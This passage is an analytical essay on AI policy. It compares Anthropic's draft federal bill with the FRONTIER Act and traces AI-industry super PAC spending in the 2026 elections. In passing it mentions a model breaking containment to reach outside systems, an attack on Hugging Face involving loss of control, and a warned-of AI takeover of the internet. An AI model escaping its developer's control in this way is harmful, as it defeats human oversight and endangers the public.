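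California's Senate Bill 1047 was a harder test in 2024, because it would have made developers take precautions before any harm occurred. OpenAI opposed it in a letter that August, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes. Its letter, in a copy linked from the San Francisco Chronicle and quoted in *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes that occurred instead of deciding how they should prevent hypothetical ones. Deterrence depends on a company being able to pay for the damage it causes, so it works badly for the disasters Anthropic warns about most. Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that the harm could exceed what any insurer could cover.

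Legislators softened California's SB 1047, replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropping plans for a new state regulator (Fortune, 2024). Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain (THE Journal, *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill. The next year Anthropic endorsed its successor, SB 53, and praised its disclosure requirements over the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates".

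### OpenAI's call for national rules

Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 letter, and asking for a law goes further than signing the voluntary White House Accord later that month. But how much such a law would constrain OpenAI depends on what it requires and when.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. Even if Congress passed the whole blueprint, it could be a long time before anyone could enforce the main parts. Other developers face the same problem, since nobody has a settled way to audit a frontier model. Anthropic admits in its proposal from the same month that independent evaluation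 is immature, but would still require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's enactment.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI wrote to lawmakers objecting to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement like one in an Illinois bill. OpenAI was therefore willing to offer a state an alternative instead of just telling it to wait for Congress.

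In California, both companies supported SB 813 and AB 1405. As first drafted in 2025, these bills concerned private certifiers for AI models and a state register of AI auditors. Supporting them fits the companies' promises to admit outside evaluators. It was also a fairly easy choice, because having its work checked threatens a developer less than having to stop.

### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

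On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly given members of Congress a draft federal bill. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill was based on the company's June proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

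The obvious comparison for Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee. The comparison below relies on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office for the FRONTIER Act. For Anthropic's draft, it relies on press reports and critics who read the text, and for coverage and penalties, on the June proposals that Anthropic (2026) published as its *Advanced AI Framework*.

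| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for two higher tiers based on revenue and spending |
| Danger that justifies halting a model | An imminent danger that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond its developer's control will kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, but also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
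| Who can halt it | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, whose order the developer can then challenge |
| Outside evaluators | They register with the department; developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result | They need a government licence and must show their independence from the industry |
| Penalties | Fines that rise with repeated violations and global revenue; no amounts | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
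| State law | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Bars new state obligations in the same three areas |

Each proposal covers some developers that the other misses. A large company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under Anthropic's proposal but not under FRONTIER. A smaller company that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earned $300 million a year and spent $800 million a year would fall under FRONTIER's "large" tier, which adds up spending over three years, but not under Anthropic's proposal. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That could become a serious gap if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, which Anthropic, in its framework, expects may happen.

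FRONTIER's daily fines are modest for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $185 million a day, so a daily fine of $1 million would take about 0.5 per cent of it and a fine of $10 million about 5 per cent. Fines that scale with revenue could be heavier, but Anthropic did not propose a percentage. FRONTIER also makes it a crime to wilfully violate an emergency order.

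The bills differ mainly in how the government could stop a model. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning if the danger was urgent enough. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the final order at a hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce officials who thought a model was dangerous would have to persuade a judge before the developer had to stop. Both bills would keep other federal agencies from stepping in, though FRONTIER's restriction covers only action on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

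### What the trigger means

Much of the argument has been over the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which Anthropic took from Californian law and FRONTIER also uses. The figures describe the harm a model threatens to cause, so officials would not have to wait for 50 deaths, and a harmless breach could be evidence that a much worse one was coming. The blogger thezvi, however, argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the July attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything because it did less harm than that.

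The word "imminent" may be the bigger obstacle. The takeover of the internet that Amodei warned of in September would do far more than $1 billion in damage, but he thought it might be 6 to 12 months away, and a judge might well decide that this was not imminent.

Under FRONTIER, developers must report any loss of control over a frontier model. Anthropic's June framework required them to report lost control only if it caused death or injury, so OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under that provision. Anthropic has since changed this. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the October draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

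### Anthropic's defence

Cimino replied to the criticism within days, in a statement that thezvi reproduced. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to put into legal language. Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but with protection against abuse of this substantial power. He accepted that the threshold for using that power could not be so high that nobody ever used it.

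On preemption, Cimino argued that some members of Congress would not vote for a law that left every state free to add its own rules. He compared AI with nuclear power, where federal safety rules also take priority. The draft kept state laws on child protection and whistleblowers and the right to sue under state common law. Anthropic would revise the text to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

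Anthropic had reasons to distrust officials with broad powers. CNA reported that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it could make sense to weaken rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers, because those are the powers a president who disliked an AI company could most easily abuse.

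### The critics' case

Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had proposed. He preferred some of its provisions to FRONTIER's because evaluators would work continuously and have better access to information. But he thought the draft was weaker overall and gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules. He was most surprised that evaluators would not need a licence. Developers would choose and pay them, so evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

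Nathan Calvin objected more strongly. By his reading, the Commerce Department would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its findings. The court would have to consider how stopping a model would harm the developer and others, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of letting the model continue. He thought a dangerous model would probably be harder to stop under this law than under existing law.

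Calvin also found a clause in Anthropic's bill that seemed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend an AI model. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, the bill could take away the remedy those states are seeking against OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, along with any similar remedy against Anthropic.

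thezvi rejected Cimino's comparison with workplace and chemical safety, because mistakes there are limited and a loss of control over AI may be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. That would protect the public better if officials are competent and honest. If they are not, a developer could lose weeks of work and many customers before a judge heard its side, though FRONTIER's expiry dates and hearings limit that risk.

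Some of the criticism of Anthropic's draft also applies to FRONTIER, the bill that critics prefer. Under FRONTIER, an evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could allow a large risk if the promised benefits were larger. The bill would also preempt state law, and Trahan's office names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of the statutes it targets.

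### Inconsistency and reasonable objection

A company can want regulation and still oppose a bad bill. In his work for LawAI, Bullock, who sells no AI, praised the safety framework in an earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan but thought the draft preempted too much state law. Someone who objects in this way identifies a fault that could be corrected, and should be willing to support the bill once it is. Anthropic came fairly close to this with SB 1047, when it asked for specific changes and gave cautious support after getting many of them. The changes also weakened the bill, so Anthropic gave up less by supporting it than it would have at the start.

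The 2026 draft's requirement for a judge's approval is also reasonable. Anthropic believed it had experienced the abuse it feared, and its June framework already listed court enforcement as an option. The high burden of proof is harder to defend, because a judge could guard against abuse without it.

Anthropic's position on state law was inconsistent. In June it wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". That framework suggested licensing evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assigning them to developers at random so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. The October draft overrode state law even though it did not require licences and Cimino said that Anthropic was still thinking about how to prevent such shopping. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, made this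 point and added that parts of the draft were weaker than existing state laws. A company that drafts a compromise may reasonably leave out some of what it wants, but Anthropic had made its strongest proposals a condition of preemption.

In other cases outsiders can't tell which kind of objection a company is making. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on a separate bill. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report from July that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. Cruz described it as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. Anthropic may have wanted it to cover more, or may have disliked a power it gave the government. According to Semafor, AI laboratories have also commented on unpublished draft text. Those comments would be better evidence of what the companies want than their public essays.

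### Money for candidates

Companies and their leaders can also try to influence laws by helping to elect lawmakers. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Andreessen Horowitz helped launch one called Leading the Future in August 2025, modelled on a committee that the cryptocurrency industry had used to reward allies and punish opponents.

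*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. The difference may include pledges and money in other parts of the network, one of which is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million of their own money rather than OpenAI's.

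The rival network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Its group Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to election filings reviewed in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei also contributed. Most of the other figures in this comparison come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

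| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million, by its own account | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

These sums are large in politics but small for the donors. Anthropic gave Public First Action about $40 million, a quarter of one per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The donation shows which candidates Anthropic preferred, but it is weak evidence that the company would accept a costly delay for safety.

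### The donors' reasons

Leading the Future says it wants one national framework for AI in place of different rules in each state. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* quotes the group's co-strategist, Zac Moffatt, on the need for "pro-innovation candidates" who understand this. A single set of rules would be easier for a small start-up to follow, but its effect on safety would depend on how strict the rules are.

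Leading the Future has not opposed every politician who wants a federal law. It supported Obernolte in his June primary and praised legislators with experience of AI, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The next month he introduced FRONTIER, a bill that would give an official power to halt a model but would also preempt much of the state law that the group dislikes.

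In a 2024 podcast endorsing Donald Trump, Andreessen and Horowitz said they would support any candidate who backed start-ups, which they called "little tech". They also complained about the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and competition. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, thinks they mainly wanted access to people in power, because they spent much of the podcast complaining that Biden would not meet them. He also doubts their concern for small companies, since Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

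John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, is among the firm's critics. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) points to the firm's investments in companion apps linked to suicide and in a platform that hosts deepfake models. These investments give the firm a direct interest in weak consumer protection, whatever its partners believe about superintelligence. Johnston also says the firm successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws.

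### Results in November

The clearest contest was Bores's June primary for a seat in Congress. He lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Leading the Future may have contributed to his defeat, but the race is poor evidence that money decided the outcome, because the side that spent less won.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, won House seats in the November elections with help from Public First. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. So Anthropic was funding a group that helped elect Wiener while proposing a federal bill that would override most of SB 53. These actions could be consistent if Anthropic expected Wiener to write a stronger national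 law, but the bill Anthropic drafted was not stronger.

Leading the Future had the higher success rate partly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. It lost several of its riskier races. Committees linked to it spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the report, supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. The Republicans Laurie Buckhout and Aaron Flint also lost after receiving more than $500,000 each.

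The country swung to the Democrats that day, so AI money cannot explain most of these results. Voters' mood may have mattered more than either network. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning in Texas and Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres. Both networks had largely withdrawn from contested races before the election. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to such races in the general election, according to The Intercept's analysis of filings, as reported by HR NEWS.

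Some donors also withdrew money. Brockman backed out of another $25 million for Leading the Future's network in September, the month OpenAI called for mandatory rules, according to New York Times reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. Either withdrawal could reflect a change of view about regulation or a judgement that the money was helping the other side.

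Such spending can also have effects that don't show up in election results. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, argues that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators out of regulating AI at all. If a legislator dropped a bill after seeing $8 million spent against Bores, the filings would not show it. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign.
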